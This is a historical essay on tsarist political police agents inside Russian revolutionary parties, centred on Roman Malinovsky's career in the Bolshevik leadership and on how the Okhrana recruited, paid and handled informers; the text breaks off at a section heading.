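# Tsarist police agents in the Bolshevik leadership and the exposure of secret cadre parties to infiltration

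## The Russian underground and the police who watched it

In 1913 Roman Malinovsky led the Bolshevik deputies in the Russian parliament, sat on the party's Central Committee, and was a paid agent of the tsar's political police. The police paid him 500 rubles a month and later 700, according to *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma*, a memoir by Badayev, a fellow deputy who did not know at the time that Malinovsky was an agent. An ordinary policeman earned 205 rubles a year, according to *Russian Hide-and-Seek*, Lauchlan's (2002) history of the political police in St Petersburg.

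Malinovsky was not the first police agent to rise so high. Evno Azef had directed assassinations for the Socialist Revolutionary Party (the SRs), a rival movement founded in 1901. *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution*, a CIA study of the émigré editor Vladimir Burtsev's career, recounts that when Burtsev accused Azef in August 1908, the SR leaders moved against Burtsev. The Bolsheviks had more reason than the SRs to feel safe, because they had designed their party with the police in mind.

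### A party half underground

The Bolsheviks were one faction of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party (RSDLP), a Marxist party founded in 1898. The party's leaders split at a congress in 1903, at first over who should count as a member. Lenin wanted to admit only people who took part in one of the party's organizations. Yuli Martov would also have admitted people who helped the party under such an organization's direction. Lenin's side took the name Bolsheviks, from the Russian for "majority", and Martov's side became the Mensheviks, the "minority". Lauchlan warns that the division was much less clear-cut among ordinary members. Malinovsky kept in contact with both factions for a long time and, according to Badayev, informed on both.

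Lenin's 1902 pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* had called for what later writers call a cadre party, a small body of selected, disciplined, often full-time members who follow central direction. He argued that the police would find it much harder to catch a few trained revolutionaries than a loose crowd of sympathizers. This argument concerns avoiding arrest and applies less to the danger that a trained revolutionary might work for the police.

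The RSDLP was illegal, but after the revolution of 1905 its members could do some of their work in the open. The revolution forced Tsar Nicholas II to grant an elected lower house, the Duma, and to loosen the rules on newspapers and trade unions. Duma deputies could attack the government in speeches and put formal questions to ministers. Malinovsky was secretary of the St Petersburg metalworkers' union from 1906 to 1909. From 1912 the Bolsheviks had a legal daily newspaper in the capital, *Pravda*.

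All of this was legal only up to a point. The authorities fined *Pravda* and confiscated issues, and local police broke up meetings that deputies held on their travels. The party's committees, conferences, smuggled literature and help to people who had escaped from exile were plainly criminal. The same people often did both legal and illegal work. Badayev hid Yakov Sverdlov, an escaped organizer, in his own apartment until the building's janitor came with Sverdlov's description and asked whether he was there.

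Lenin considered *Pravda* and the Duma group the party's two main channels to the masses. In a passage that Badayev reprints, Lenin says that he and his associate Grigory Zinoviev wrote for *Pravda* every day, and he estimates that it influenced forty to sixty thousand workers. But workers did not always act on direction from above. When workers in St Petersburg struck in support of the Social Democratic deputies at the opening of the Duma in 1912, three local groups called the strike, one of them a circle of union organizers. Badayev says that the Bolsheviks' city committee took no part in calling it.

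On paper, the Central Committee governed the party between congresses. Lenin's supporters elected a new committee, including Malinovsky, at a conference in Prague in January 1912, but it could seldom meet. Lenin and Zinoviev lived abroad, settling in Austrian-ruled Kraków in the summer of 1912. The members who worked inside Russia formed a Russian Bureau. Most of them lived under false names and changed apartments often, and the police kept catching them and sending them back to exile. Malinovsky headed this bureau, according to a review of Ralph Carter Elwood's biography *Roman Malinovsky*. His Duma seat let him live under his own name and meet people openly, which hardly anyone else at that level could do. The committee therefore had good practical reasons to put much of its business through him.

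### The Okhrana

Historians use *Okhrana*, which means "security" or "protection", for a group of offices under the Interior Ministry that carried out political policing between 1881 and 1917. Lauchlan explains that the state never used the word as an official title, and that the revolutionaries preferred a contemptuous form of it, *okhranka*.

The Police Department, at 16 Fontanka in St Petersburg, directed the political police and ran the ordinary police as well. From 1898 its Special Section handled secret political work from the top floor, behind a single guarded entrance. Ten to fifteen intelligence officers worked there with about as many clerks. The officers collected reports from below, compared and filed them, and sent instructions back, but did no investigating in the field. After 1907 they divided the work largely by target, with one desk for the Socialist Revolutionaries, another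 for the Social Democrats and another for codes and ciphers.

The security sections, the operational offices in the cities, did the investigating. St Petersburg had had one since 1866 and Moscow since 1880. In 1902 the Police Department began to open them across the provinces, and by 1907 there were 27. Most of their senior officers came from the Corps of Gendarmes, a uniformed military police. Gendarmes outside the sections questioned prisoners after an arrest and prepared the case for the prosecution. In 1913 and 1914 a new assistant minister, Vladimir Dzhunkovsky, closed almost all the provincial sections, put their staff under the gendarmes, and got rid of Malinovsky.

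The head of the St Petersburg section could bypass the chain of command by reporting directly to the minister, and he used this right to limit the Special Section's involvement in his work. A former deputy director of the Police Department complained in 1917 that he and his colleagues had learned of arrests in the capital from the newspapers. In 1910 the Special Section took direct control of the most important agents.

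The Okhrana had a foreign bureau in Paris. Fischer (1997), in *Okhrana*, the introduction to a CIA collection on the bureau, writes that by the 1880s about 5,000 Russian émigrés lived in France, most of them in or near the capital, and that revolutionary groups across Europe looked to the city as their centre. Fischer dates the bureau's opening to 1883 and Lauchlan to 1884, but Kronenbitter, in *Paris Okhrana 1885-1905*, writes that Pyotr Rachkovsky found no files and no office when he arrived to take over in March 1885. The embassy gave him two rooms in a side wing, and he put bars on the windows and an extra lock in the hall. The chief and his office staff seldom numbered more than eight, and they depended heavily on the goodwill of the French police and on the detectives and agents they hired.

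### Letters, detectives and agents

The police learned about the revolutionaries in three ways, and the easiest to hide was reading their mail. Officials in "black cabinets", secret offices at the main post offices, opened letters, copied the interesting ones and resealed them, which was against the law. A Soviet historian who later searched the archives found seven of these offices, though revolutionaries had believed that every city had one. A police report of 1910 lists only 49 officials working in them. They were still good at the job, and copied 14,221 letters in 1907. Many revolutionaries made the work easier by taking their ciphers from the same published handbook, which the police also had.

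To protect this source, officers who passed on the contents of a letter wrote that they had them "according to agent information". A reader today who takes the phrase literally will credit a spy inside the party with information that came from an intercepted letter. Lauchlan describes how, in the 1920s, the Soviet police arrested people as former Okhrana agents when the only evidence against them was that the Okhrana had once read their letters and entered each of them in its files as an "author of agent information".

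Plainclothes detectives followed suspects and noted whom they met and where they slept. Janitors helped, as Badayev discovered. This work was slow and needed many people. According to an audit made after the monarchy fell, the St Petersburg section spent 53 per cent of its budget on it and 23 per cent on agents.

The police called the detectives their external agency and the agents inside the parties their internal agency. The highest grade of agent, the "secret collaborator", belonged to a revolutionary organization. He was recruited, paid and protected by a policeman called a case officer, and the two met in an apartment kept for the purpose. Copied letters, detectives and agents worked best together. A letter might contain a name and a detective might find an address, and the case officer could then ask his agents who the person was. But only an agent could readily supply some information,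 such as what a committee had decided the night before or who was to leave for Moscow the next week.

Russian revolutionaries called the detective in the street a "spy" and the police agent in their own ranks a "provocateur". These terms are misleading. Strictly, a provocateur incites other people to commit a crime, while a police agent, as historians generally use the term, is a member who reports to the police and may never incite anyone. Badayev calls Malinovsky an "agent-provocateur" throughout but mostly accuses him of informing. He says Malinovsky gave the police the real names behind false ones, the addresses of literature stores, and lists of people who gave money to *Pravda*. One episode does fit the strict sense of the term. Shortly before he resigned, Malinovsky urged the Bolshevik deputies to walk out of the Duma and call the masses to revolutionary action, and they refused.

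How often the Okhrana practised real provocation is disputed. Kronenbitter, who wrote for the CIA's journal and worked from the Okhrana's own papers, calls it a "formally banned practice" and thinks Rachkovsky's operations were probably the only ones the police deliberately planned. In the main one, in 1890, his agent Landesen encouraged a group of émigrés in Paris to plot the tsar's murder. Rachkovsky tipped off the French police, and Landesen arranged for the émigrés to be carrying their weapons and written instructions when the police arrived. However, a formal ban is weak evidence of what case officers allowed. An agent who had risen to lead a revolutionary party could hardly keep his place without encouraging others to break the law.

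### Dates

Until 1918 Russia kept the Julian calendar, which in the twentieth century ran 13 days behind the Gregorian calendar of Western Europe. The Bolshevik government switched calendars by skipping from 31 January 1918 to 14 February. The "February Revolution" of 1917 therefore took place largely in March by the Western calendar, and the "October Revolution" in November. Historians call the two systems old style and new style, and some editors print both dates. An article on Malinovsky by Lenin (1917), for example, is dated "June 30 (17), 1917". Émigrés in Western Europe used one calendar while the people they wrote to in Russia used the other. A letter posted in Kraków on 14 May and delivered three days later would have reached St Petersburg on 4 May by the Russian calendar.

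| Date (old style until February 1918, new style in brackets) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1902 | Lenin publishes *What Is to Be Done?* The Police Department begins to open security sections in the provinces. |
| 1903 | The leaders of the RSDLP split into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks. |
| 27 April (10 May) 1906 | The first Duma meets. |
| August 1908 | Burtsev accuses Azef, the head of the SRs' assassins, of working for the police. |
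| 1910 | Malinovsky becomes an agent of the Moscow security section. |
| 1912 | The Prague conference elects Lenin and Malinovsky to the Central Committee in January. *Pravda* appears in the spring. Malinovsky wins a Duma seat in the autumn. |
| November 1913 | The Bolshevik deputies form a Duma faction of their own, with Malinovsky as chairman. |
| May 1914 | Malinovsky resigns his seat without warning and leaves Russia. |
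| February–March 1917 | The monarchy falls. Crowds burn police files, and the new Provisional Government opens an inquiry into the old regime. |
| 5 November 1918 | A revolutionary tribunal in Moscow tries Malinovsky and condemns him to death. |

### Where the evidence comes from

The best evidence on the agents is in the Okhrana's own files, many of which no longer exist. In the first days of the February Revolution, crowds threw the papers of the St Petersburg security section into the street and burned them. Lauchlan counts 6,058 surviving files from that office, against 51,326 from the smaller Moscow office. Police burned some files too. The Moscow staff picked out files on secret agents for destruction, and two of the most powerful chiefs, Rachkovsky and Alexander Gerasimov, had taken their most sensitive papers with them when they left their posts. The losses are therefore heaviest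 among the records most useful for studying the agents, and the absence of a name from the surviving files is only weak evidence that someone was not an agent.

The files that survived in Russia stayed closed from the 1920s until the early 1990s, so most of the older books on the subject, including Elwood's biography of Malinovsky, rest on other material. According to Fischer, Vasily Maklakov, the last pre-Bolshevik ambassador to France, packed the Paris files into sixteen crates and swore that he had burned them when the Bolsheviks asked for them in 1925. The Hoover Institution in California acquired them in 1926, but they did not come to light until 1957. Readers need some caution even with intact files, because the officers who wrote them were usually also reporting on their own success.

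The police chiefs' testimony after they lost power is a second body of evidence. The Provisional Government set up a commission in March 1917 to question the old regime's ministers and policemen, and some of them gave evidence again for Malinovsky's trial. Lauchlan thinks the commission did more to expose the autocracy's sordid side than to build serious prosecutions. Many of the witnesses were prisoners with old rivals to blame. Dzhunkovsky testified that he had removed Malinovsky because he could not tolerate a police agent in parliament. Badayev refuses to believe him and suspects either that the agent had become too useful to the revolution or that Dzhunkovsky wanted to discredit his predecessors. Such testimony is more reliable on dates and procedures, which a rival or a file could contradict, than on motives.

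The memoirs that party members wrote in the 1920s are slanted the opposite way and shaped by hindsight. Badayev claims that a careful analysis of Malinovsky's Duma speeches shows how little revolutionary content they had. But he also reports that when Malinovsky resigned in 1914, the other deputies blamed nerves and a hot temper, and announced in *Pravda* that they had no facts on which to accuse him. The second account is more believable because it does Badayev no credit. By the mid-1920s the Soviet police were hunting for former Okhrana agents, and few memoirists probably wanted to recall how warmly they had trusted one. They had also been on the winning side. Badayev quotes Lenin's verdict that Malinovsky ruined individuals but could not hold back the party's growth, which a loyal Bolshevik of the 1920s would have wanted to repeat whether or not it was true.

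## What the police files show about the agents

Estimates of the number of Okhrana agents vary widely. Valerian Agafonov, the Okhrana's first socialist historian, thought it had employed up to 40,000 spies. The archivist Zinaida Peregudova later estimated from the police records that it had about 10,000 over its whole history, and never more than 2,000 at one time. Around a fifth of them worked at some point inside the RSDLP, which included the Mensheviks as well as the Bolsheviks.

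The police budget supports the lower count. In 1914 the internal agency had about 550,000 rubles to spend across the empire. That would have given 2,000 people 275 rubles each for the year, somewhat more than an ordinary policeman's wage, but 40,000 people would have received less than 14 rubles each, and few would have informed regularly for so little. Agafonov may have meant everyone who had ever served, but even then his figure is four times Peregudova's. Lauchlan (2005), in *Security Policing in Late Imperial Russia*, attributes much of the rumour and exaggeration about the Okhrana to its secrecy.

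Peregudova's two totals are consistent because most secret agents lasted less than two years. If two years had been the average, 10,000 agents over the 36 years from 1881 to 1917 would mean about 550 serving at any one time. The number was probably well below that in the 1880s. Shcherbakova (2013), in *The Union of People's Vengeance*, writes that the internal agency barely existed in the Police Department's first years, when local gendarmes mostly depended on chance information. The revolutionary writer Victor Serge, in *What Everyone Should Know About Repression*, dates the real growth of the Okhrana to after 1900, when officers who thought such work dishonourable were replaced by younger men who did not.

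Alexei Vasilyev, the last director of the Police Department, insisted on a maximum of 1,000. Kronenbitter takes this as the Okhrana's entire staff, but it makes more sense as a count of agents alone, because the St Petersburg section had up to 250 detectives and perhaps 200 agents. Vasilyev had a reason to understate the number. The Provisional Government's commission, which had strong reason to find as many agents as it could, identified about 600.

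Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an agent. The police recognized two grades below the secret collaborator. A "piece-worker" occasionally sold them information, and an "auxiliary agent" had contacts in the underground but did not know what went on inside the parties. Schleifmann (1983), in *The Internal Agency*, gives the example of a worker who heard at the factory when and where a meeting would take place. The police paid such people by the item. At its peak, the St Petersburg section supervised 244 informers in the provinces around the capital, and only a fifth of them were secret collaborators. If that proportion held across the empire, only about 400 of 2,000 agents would have belonged to a revolutionary organization and reported on it regularly.

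### A few agents in the right places

The numbers for individual offices are small too. The Moscow section had 147 informants at its height. Fifty-two of its informants were Social Democrats, but only 15 to 18 of these were active at any one time. Alexander Gerasimov, who ran the St Petersburg section from 1905 to 1909, remembered having just under 200 agents. The foreign bureau in Paris never had more than 22, of whom 12 reported on the SRs, five on the Social Democrats and five on the anarchists. Kronenbitter's *Paris Okhrana: Final Phase* describes two case officers there in mid-1911, one with 13 agents and the other with nine, which also makes 22.

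Twenty-two people could still learn a great deal about a small community. Between 1910 and 1914 the SRs had 140 registered members in Paris, and 14 of them were police agents. The Okhrana also preferred to recruit in the parties' central bodies. Local groups wrote to the centre for money, literature and instructions, so one agent there could give away people in many towns whom he had never met. After arrests, each local group would naturally look for a traitor among its own members.

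The case of Ventsion Dolin, an agent among the anarchists, shows how much a single agent could uncover. In 1908 his case officer sent him from Ekaterinoslav, in Ukraine, to Paris, and he came back with the mailing list of an underground anarchist paper, *Burevestnik*. Kronenbitter's *Okhrana Agent Dolin* reports that the list helped him locate two of the paper's printing shops in Russia, several stores of propaganda and hidden weapons, and the route by which the anarchists moved people and literature into the country. The information was relevant to police offices all over the empire, and an anarchist who saw the resulting arrests could easily have thought that dozens of informers were responsible.

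In Schleifmann's account, the number of police agents in a movement depended on its size, its organization and how much its activity interested the police. She argues that the police wrongly assumed a larger organization was always a greater threat. They also gave agents' reports priority over other evidence, although the reports were slanted, and so sometimes concentrated their efforts in the wrong places.

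### Recruiting a prisoner

The Police Department recruited virtually all its high-level agents from people it had just arrested, though in 1909 it claimed in a newspaper that all its internal agents were undercover policemen. Someone who already belonged to a revolutionary party needed no invented past, and other members could vouch for him. The police could offer him freedom and a salary instead of prison or exile.

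In February 1907 the interior minister, Pyotr Stolypin, issued instructions on running the internal agency, including whom officers should approach. Varfolomeev (2009), in *A Charter of Liberties of the Department of Police*, describes the version that the Provisional Government's commission found. According to this version, the best candidates were revolutionaries under arrest, people who had a weak character, needed money or had fled from exile, and members who were disappointed with their party or felt wronged by it. If a prisoner agreed, the officer was to arrange with the prosecutors to remove any record of interrogation that might expose the prisoner. Police chiefs told the commission that prosecutors used to leave the room while the gendarme made his offer and return afterwards.

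Sergei Zubatov, who had been an agent before he ran the Moscow section, preferred to persuade prisoners. He talked to them over tea in his office and tried to convince them that the revolutionary cause was mistaken. Alexander Spiridovich, a gendarme officer who headed the Kiev section, agreed that agents who served from conviction were the most valuable, but called them the rarest.

Other officers relied on pressure. Mikhail Rips, a revolutionary arrested in 1909, said the police left him in a cell for 27 hours without food or a bed. Then, by his account, Mikhail von Kotten of the Moscow section warned him that he faced a long exile in Siberia and offered to let him go if he would work for the Okhrana. Rips told this story while on trial in Paris for shooting von Kotten, so he had good reason to make the officer look bad, but the bargain he described is consistent with the instructions.

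### Returning without suspicion

A revolutionary who came home too soon after his arrest would have to explain how he got out. Colonel Eremin, a head of the Police Department's Special Section, arranged prison escapes for his recruits without telling prison staff. He staged one for Solomon Ryss, a member of the Maximalists, a terrorist group that had broken away from the SRs. The escape was so convincing that the authorities tried Ryss's guards and sentenced them to hard labour. Staged escapes were believable partly because tsarist prisons guarded political prisoners badly and real escapes were common.

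Dolin's career shows how the police could use arrest as cover for an agent. He began informing on the Bund, a Jewish socialist party, in 1900, while he was still at school. In 1904 he was out of work as an agent and asked his former case officer to put him in prison, because he planned to join the anarchists and thought a prison term would raise his standing with them. The police took him to Zhitomir, where he had lived before, and a court sentenced him for offences that someone else had committed. The anarchists welcomed him when he was released.

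Four years later Dolin offered to help the police catch a woman named Taratuta, whom they wanted for several killings. His case officer arrested him with her and several other conspirators, then released him, supposedly for lack of evidence. In November 1909 he gave the Odessa police enough information to arrest the city's whole anarchist underground, and they arrested him again too. His case officer had promised to let him escape on the way into exile, but the branch chief thought this too risky and sent him to a place near the Arctic coast with the people he had betrayed. He escaped about four months later with 500 rubles and a false passport from the police.

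The instructions addressed the risk that an agent would attract suspicion if he was always the only one left free. Varfolomeev quotes Nikolai Muravyov, the lawyer who chaired the 1917 commission, on the practice of leaving several other revolutionaries free as well. This hid the agent and gave the group a chance to grow again, so that he would have something to report on. Muravyov quoted a police expression for this that means roughly "for breeding".

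An agent who went undetected long enough could end up judging suspected agents. After the police used information from Dolin to arrest a network of conspirators, the anarchists in London suspected Muzil, a veteran comrade who had arrived from the same region at about the same time. They trusted Dolin enough to put him in charge of the investigation and give him a seat on the tribunal. Dolin reported that Muzil was an agent, and the anarchists shut Muzil out of secret work. Evidence that emerged after the revolution cleared Muzil.

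### Case officers and their checks

Each case officer had about ten agents, and the head of the St Petersburg section handled his five to seven best agents himself. Zubatov told his officers to think of an agent as a married woman with whom they were having an affair, because one careless step would ruin her. Only the case officer and a special office at headquarters were supposed to know who an agent was. Ideally, no more than three to five agents knew of any one meeting flat. Under the rules, the case officer had to arrive first if he met an agent in a restaurant, and he could never leave an agent alone in the flat.

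The arrangements were looser abroad. In its early years the Paris bureau had hardly any case officers for its inside agents, and Kronenbitter thinks many agents had to manage themselves. Police offices in Moscow, Kiev and Odessa also sent their own people to Western Europe without telling Paris. By 1911 the bureau had case officers, but most of their agents lived in other cities and reported by cable and registered letter, which made it hard for the officers to judge an agent's nerves or notice that he had been drinking.

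Because agents could lie, the police checked their reports against intercepted letters, detectives' observations and the central card index. They also placed several agents in the same organization without telling them about each other. Dolin lost his first position because of another agent's report. His case officer had ordered him to stop gambling, but the other agent saw him lose heavily at dice and heard his comrades wonder where he got the money. The police had just arrested several people close to him. The officer dismissed him and told him to go home to his parents.

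Officers often ignored these rules, and headquarters had to keep repeating them. In 1907, citing persistent rumours of the practice, it reminded officers not to send secret collaborators to follow people in the street. After the SRs discovered in 1908 that Azef was an agent, the St Petersburg section dismissed a large number of informers, most of them SRs. Headquarters also circulated blacklists, and the one for November 1910 had 136 names. Dismissals that year were for blackmail, theft, extortion and what the police called an "inclination towards provocation". The instructions advised officers to choose new recruits with special caution but did not tell them how to recognize a disloyal one.

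### Pay and motive

Agents near the top of a party could become rich by the standards of the time, as Malinovsky did, but most did not. Between 1902 and 1914 the foreign bureau had 39 top-level agents among the SRs, Social Democrats and anarchists, and 33 of them earned less than 100 rubles a month. In the provinces around the capital, secret collaborators earned between 40 and 75 rubles. A detective who followed suspects in the street earned about 50 rubles, with much less risk of being murdered than an agent whose comrades might discover him.

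These salaries don't include bonuses. Dolin's salary of 100 rubles a month in 1904 was higher than any other agent's in his area. In 1908 he asked for 500 rubles for the arrest of Taratuta alone, and headquarters agreed. It also offered him 200 for the Russian part of the *Burevestnik* mailing list and paid him 400 for another operation at the end of the year. Given how he gambled, he probably cared a great deal about the money. A few other agents had extremely high regular salaries. Maria Zagorskaya, who reported on the SRs from abroad, earned more than 1,000 rubles a month.

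For most agents the salary still seems too small to explain why they took the risk. Fear of prison is the most likely reason they agreed, given how the police recruited. Some agents also enjoyed the power and the attention, and officers encouraged this by inviting them to dinner or asking their opinion. The police officer V. N. Russiyan thought the typical agent was an adventurer who wanted to play an important role, and that some took sadistic pleasure in deciding what happened to other people.

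Some agents served from conviction. In a 1911 memorandum quoted in Kronenbitter's *The Okhrana's Female Agents*, the Interior Ministry praised Anna Serebryakova for 25 years of work in Moscow and attributed it to her strong personal beliefs. Officials praising a colleague are not the most reliable source on her motives, but she could probably have earned the money more safely than by keeping up a pretence for 25 years.

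An agent's conviction could also wear off. Zubatov persuaded Maria Vilbushevich, a young Jewish revolutionary, to change sides and sent her back to the underground in Minsk. She later wrote to him that she was beginning to hate him. She explained that she could bear to betray people only to an honest man, and she had started to wonder whether his talk about God and the tsar was just a way to get promoted. If she became sure of it, she would confess to everyone. A case officer could check an agent's facts against an intercepted letter, but he had no similar way to check whether the agent's loyalties had changed.

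### Orders that agents could not obey

The police instructions forbade agents to take part in crimes or lead others into them. They also told agents not to hold back from active party work, which agents needed to secure their position. Since almost all work in an illegal party was criminal, no agent could follow both orders.

The police dealt with the contradiction by making the case officer responsible. The instructions that Varfolomeev describes allowed an agent to store illegal literature, weapons or explosives, or to lend his home for a meeting, if the police gave permission. Before approving active participation, officers had to weigh how much it would help the investigation. Maximilian Trusevich, a former director of the Police Department, told the 1917 commission that the police had distinguished between "collaboration" and "provocation". In practice, they treated an agent's crime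 as collaboration if his officer had approved it.

Under another rule, the police were to find a party's centre and destroy it when it was most active, and not to spoil an investigation for the sake of a printing press or an unused store of weapons. Muravyov pointed out that the law required the police to stop a crime as soon as they discovered it. Because an agent's officer wanted a busy organization to arrest, an agent who was paid for results had an obvious reason to encourage its activity. Varfolomeev goes further and argues that the rule forced agents into provocation, but that is too strong, because an agent could simply wait for his comrades to act.

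Muravyov called the instructions the Police Department's "charter of liberties" in a speech to a congress of soviets in June 1917. His audience was sympathetic, and Varfolomeev finds him naive about the revolutionaries, whom Muravyov described as good-natured and trusting. But the rules he read out came from the police, and the cases in the files fit them.

In November 1908 a group of anarchists in Geneva planned to smuggle counterfeit rubles into Khotin, near the Austrian border, and exchange them for real ones with the help of the chief accountant at the state treasury there. They threw dice to choose who would go, and Dolin won. He told his case officer that he could not refuse. With police approval, he gave the accountant 3,000 rubles from an earlier robbery, crossed into Austria, and brought the accountant back 16,000 in counterfeit notes. The police then arrested the accountant and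 broke up the local group. The plot was not Dolin's idea, but he carried the money at every stage, and it is hard to say whether it would have gone ahead without him.

Von Kotten had handled a more dangerous case in January 1906. Zinaida Zhuchenko, his agent among the SRs in Moscow, told him that her group meant to kill Pavel Kurlov, the governor of Minsk. An arrest might have exposed her, so von Kotten asked her for the bomb, disarmed it and gave it back. The assassin threw it and it bounced off Kurlov's head. The police caught the assassin, and he was hanged. Kurlov later took charge of the political police. He said that using agents was not legal but necessary.

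### Agents who turned on their officers

Von Kotten could defuse the bomb because Zhuchenko was loyal to him. The police had already learned that a disloyal agent could get his handler killed. In the early 1880s Georgy Sudeikin, who ran the security section in St Petersburg, recruited Sergei Degaev, a leader of People's Will, the revolutionary organization that had killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. With Degaev's help the police nearly destroyed the organization in the capital. When his comrades found out, they demanded that he kill Sudeikin to earn a pardon, and he did so in December 1883.

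A similar murder took place in December 1909. Colonel Karpov, the new head of the St Petersburg section, had let his agent Alexander Petrov move into the flat where they met, and Petrov blew him up there. The director of the Police Department then reminded officers never to leave an agent alone in such a flat. The section did not use detectives to watch its own agent, though they might have noticed that something was wrong. In 1905 another agent, a Social Democrat named Rudenko, wounded Spiridovich in Kiev.

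Ryss did more damage than either Degaev or Petrov, using a rule meant to protect agents. After the police helped him escape in 1906, he persuaded them to stop watching the Maximalists by arguing that their detectives might give him away. The police thereby gave up their only independent way to check on Ryss, who was still loyal to the group. In August, the Maximalists organized the bombing of Stolypin's summer house, which killed 27 people, though Stolypin survived.

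It is often unclear when an agent changed sides. Rips shot and wounded von Kotten in Paris in May 1909, a few months after von Kotten had recruited him. Kronenbitter says the revolutionaries had planted Rips from the start, and Rips claimed he had only pretended to accept the offer. He may equally have been a real agent who, after Burtsev exposed him in Paris, tried to redeem himself as Degaev had. An exposed agent had good reason to say he had always been loyal to the revolution. Metalnikov, one of the St Petersburg section's agents among the SRs, later made the same claim, but the police files describe him as loyal to the police.

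These attacks made the police suspicious of each other. The Police Department had Gerasimov followed, although he had been its most successful chief in the capital. A former head of the Special Section told the 1917 commission that Stolypin feared Gerasimov might arrange his murder. According to him, Stolypin took Gerasimov along on his visits to the tsar because he thought Gerasimov would not order an attack in which he might die himself. The story comes from a rival department and may be only gossip, but senior policemen could believe such things about each other.

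The police had traitors in their own offices too. In 1913 Burtsev was exposing one agent after another in Paris, and Alexander Krasilnikov, the head of the foreign bureau, suspected a leak among his staff. When he kept his deputy, Boris Sushkov, in Russia, Burtsev was visibly upset and asked an assistant, who was a police agent, to find Sushkov's address. Krasilnikov then had a case officer of Sushkov's build rent a house in Sushkov's name and take a walk each evening in a similar hat and glasses. Burtsev approached the man in the street, looked at him closely and hurried away. Sushkov had apparently spent months breaking the small bureau's strict rules about who could know an agent's name. Kronenbitter found no record of what happened to him, but Burtsev never exposed another agent.

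### Names that are missing

Fear of such leaks is one reason the files are incomplete. Krasilnikov's case officers edited each agent's report, destroyed the original, and sent the new version to the Paris office unsigned, with only a code term to show its source. The office removed the code term before forwarding the report to St Petersburg, so a historian can't identify the informer from the headquarters copy. The surviving Paris papers include reports from agents in the field, but many of these will be the case officers' versions.

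In 1904 provincial police chiefs did not have to tell police headquarters in St Petersburg who their agents were, so a count based on the central records will miss some agents. It may also count others more than once. Dolin was "Lenin" (unconnected with the Bolshevik leader) in Ekaterinoslav, "Aleksandrov" in Odessa and "Sharl" in Switzerland. Without the papers that connect these names, he would look like three agents.

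Crowds burned the St Petersburg section's papers, but 185 personal files on agents, kept under code names, survive for 1910 to 1917. This figure can only be a minimum. Nobody can check Gerasimov's own estimate, because he said he had destroyed many of the agents' records. The state archive's catalogue also includes lists of the section's agents from 1908 to 1913. These entries carry a 1972 order to transfer the lists to what was probably a secret department. When a historian asked to see the lists after the Soviet collapse, the archive refused and then told him they no longer existed.

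Later investigators added to the 1917 commission's 600 names, but many agents must have died undiscovered. Rumours that other agents held senior positions in the Bolshevik party have circulated ever since, and the surviving records cannot confirm or disprove them.

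## Roman Malinovsky and the other agents near Lenin

Historians can follow Malinovsky's career more fully than that of any other agent in the Bolshevik leadership. His police superiors testified about him after the monarchy fell, he defended himself in court for six hours, and Badayev later wrote up the case using the trial evidence. The most important witness was Stepan Beletsky, who dealt with Malinovsky personally and became director of the Police Department in 1912. Badayev lists Beletsky among the witnesses at the trial in November 1918, but the Bolsheviks had shot Beletsky on 5 September. The court can only have had statements he made earlier, perhaps while he was a prisoner of the Provisional Government, and could not question him about them.

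### From burglary to the metalworkers' union

Malinovsky came from a Polish Catholic peasant family in the province of Płock, and both his parents died while he was a child. As a young man he committed several robberies, and he spent 1899 to 1902 in prison for the last one, a break-in. He also faced a charge of attempted rape. After his release he joined the Izmailovsky Guards, reportedly by impersonating a cousin with the same name. By 1906 he had left the army and was working a lathe in a St Petersburg factory, and he soon became secretary of the metalworkers' union.

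Malinovsky at first leaned towards the Mensheviks, who thought that unions should run their own affairs, while the Bolsheviks wanted the party to control them. The police arrested him five times. One of these arrests came in November 1909, according to the historian Bertram Wolfe's *Strange Communists I Have Known* (1966), quoted on the Spartacus Educational page *Roman Malinovsky*. By Wolfe's account, Malinovsky told the police about a secret meeting of workers' delegates to a congress against alcoholism, and he was in the room when they raided it. The police released him in January 1910 but banned him from the capital, so he lost his union post. That spring he moved to Moscow.

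Sources disagree about when Malinovsky became a police agent. Badayev writes that he offered his services in Moscow in 1910, after the police had arrested him with a group of party workers, and that they enrolled him as "Portnoi", the Russian for "tailor". The Spartacus page dates this arrest to May. But Wolfe writes that in March he was already on the Moscow section's payroll at 50 rubles a month, no longer an occasional "piece-worker". If Wolfe's date is right, the police recruited him before the May arrest.

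Malinovsky told the court that he had refused the police's first offer because he did not see how he could play a double role, and that he had given in when they threatened to reveal his criminal record. This account suited his defence that the police had blackmailed him. The payroll is better evidence, and it suggests that he sold information in St Petersburg before 1910. Badayev thinks earlier dealings were possible, and Executed Today's *1918 Roman Malinovsky tinker tailor soldier spy* (2013) also describes them as possible. The St Petersburg section's records, which might have settled the question, were burned. A story that he began by informing on his fellow soldiers in the Guards has much less support.

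### The Prague conference

In Moscow Malinovsky went to every meeting he could. Badayev blames him for the arrests of the Central Committee members working in Russia, a new Bolshevik centre in Tula, and a group led by Vladimir Milyutin that wanted to reconcile the party's factions. The police often arrested Malinovsky with the others and let him go after a few days. Sometimes they released everyone and then, over the next couple of weeks, rearrested everyone except him.

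Malinovsky's instructions changed before the Prague conference of January 1912. Beletsky, then the Police Department's deputy director, told him to declare himself a Bolshevik and get as close to Lenin as he could. Beletsky testified that he also excused Malinovsky from betraying individuals and meetings, though not from reporting on them, because arrests his comrades could trace to him would endanger this more important task.

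Wolfe adds that the police could excuse him because they had other agents in Moscow. One of them, Kukushkin, had just taken over the city's Bolshevik organization, and three more, Romanov, Poskrebukhin and Marakushev, were helping him. These agents had risen because the police arrested the people whose posts they wanted, along with anyone who suspected them or stood in their way.

Malinovsky impressed Lenin at the Prague conference. Wolfe describes Malinovsky at the time as a vigorous, excitable man who drank heavily and spoke crudely but well. The conference elected him to a Central Committee of seven. Lenin had ordered that no person or organization know about the meeting, but the police learned every detail.

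Eighteen people attended the conference, sixteen Bolsheviks and two Mensheviks. Historians have identified two police agents among them, Malinovsky and Romanov, who came from Moscow. A rumour holds that ten of the thirteen delegates were agents, which is wrong about the size of the conference. Ten would also have been an extraordinary number of agents at one meeting, because even the large Moscow section never had more than 18 active agents among the Social Democrats, and most of the delegates came from other cities. So many files are missing that nobody can rule out a third agent. But one agent was enough to report everything the delegates said, so the police's detailed knowledge of the conference is not evidence that there were many. Lauchlan warns that much of what people once took for granted about the Okhrana turned out to be myth when the Russian archives opened, and the story of the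 ten delegates is probably a myth too.

### How the police got him elected

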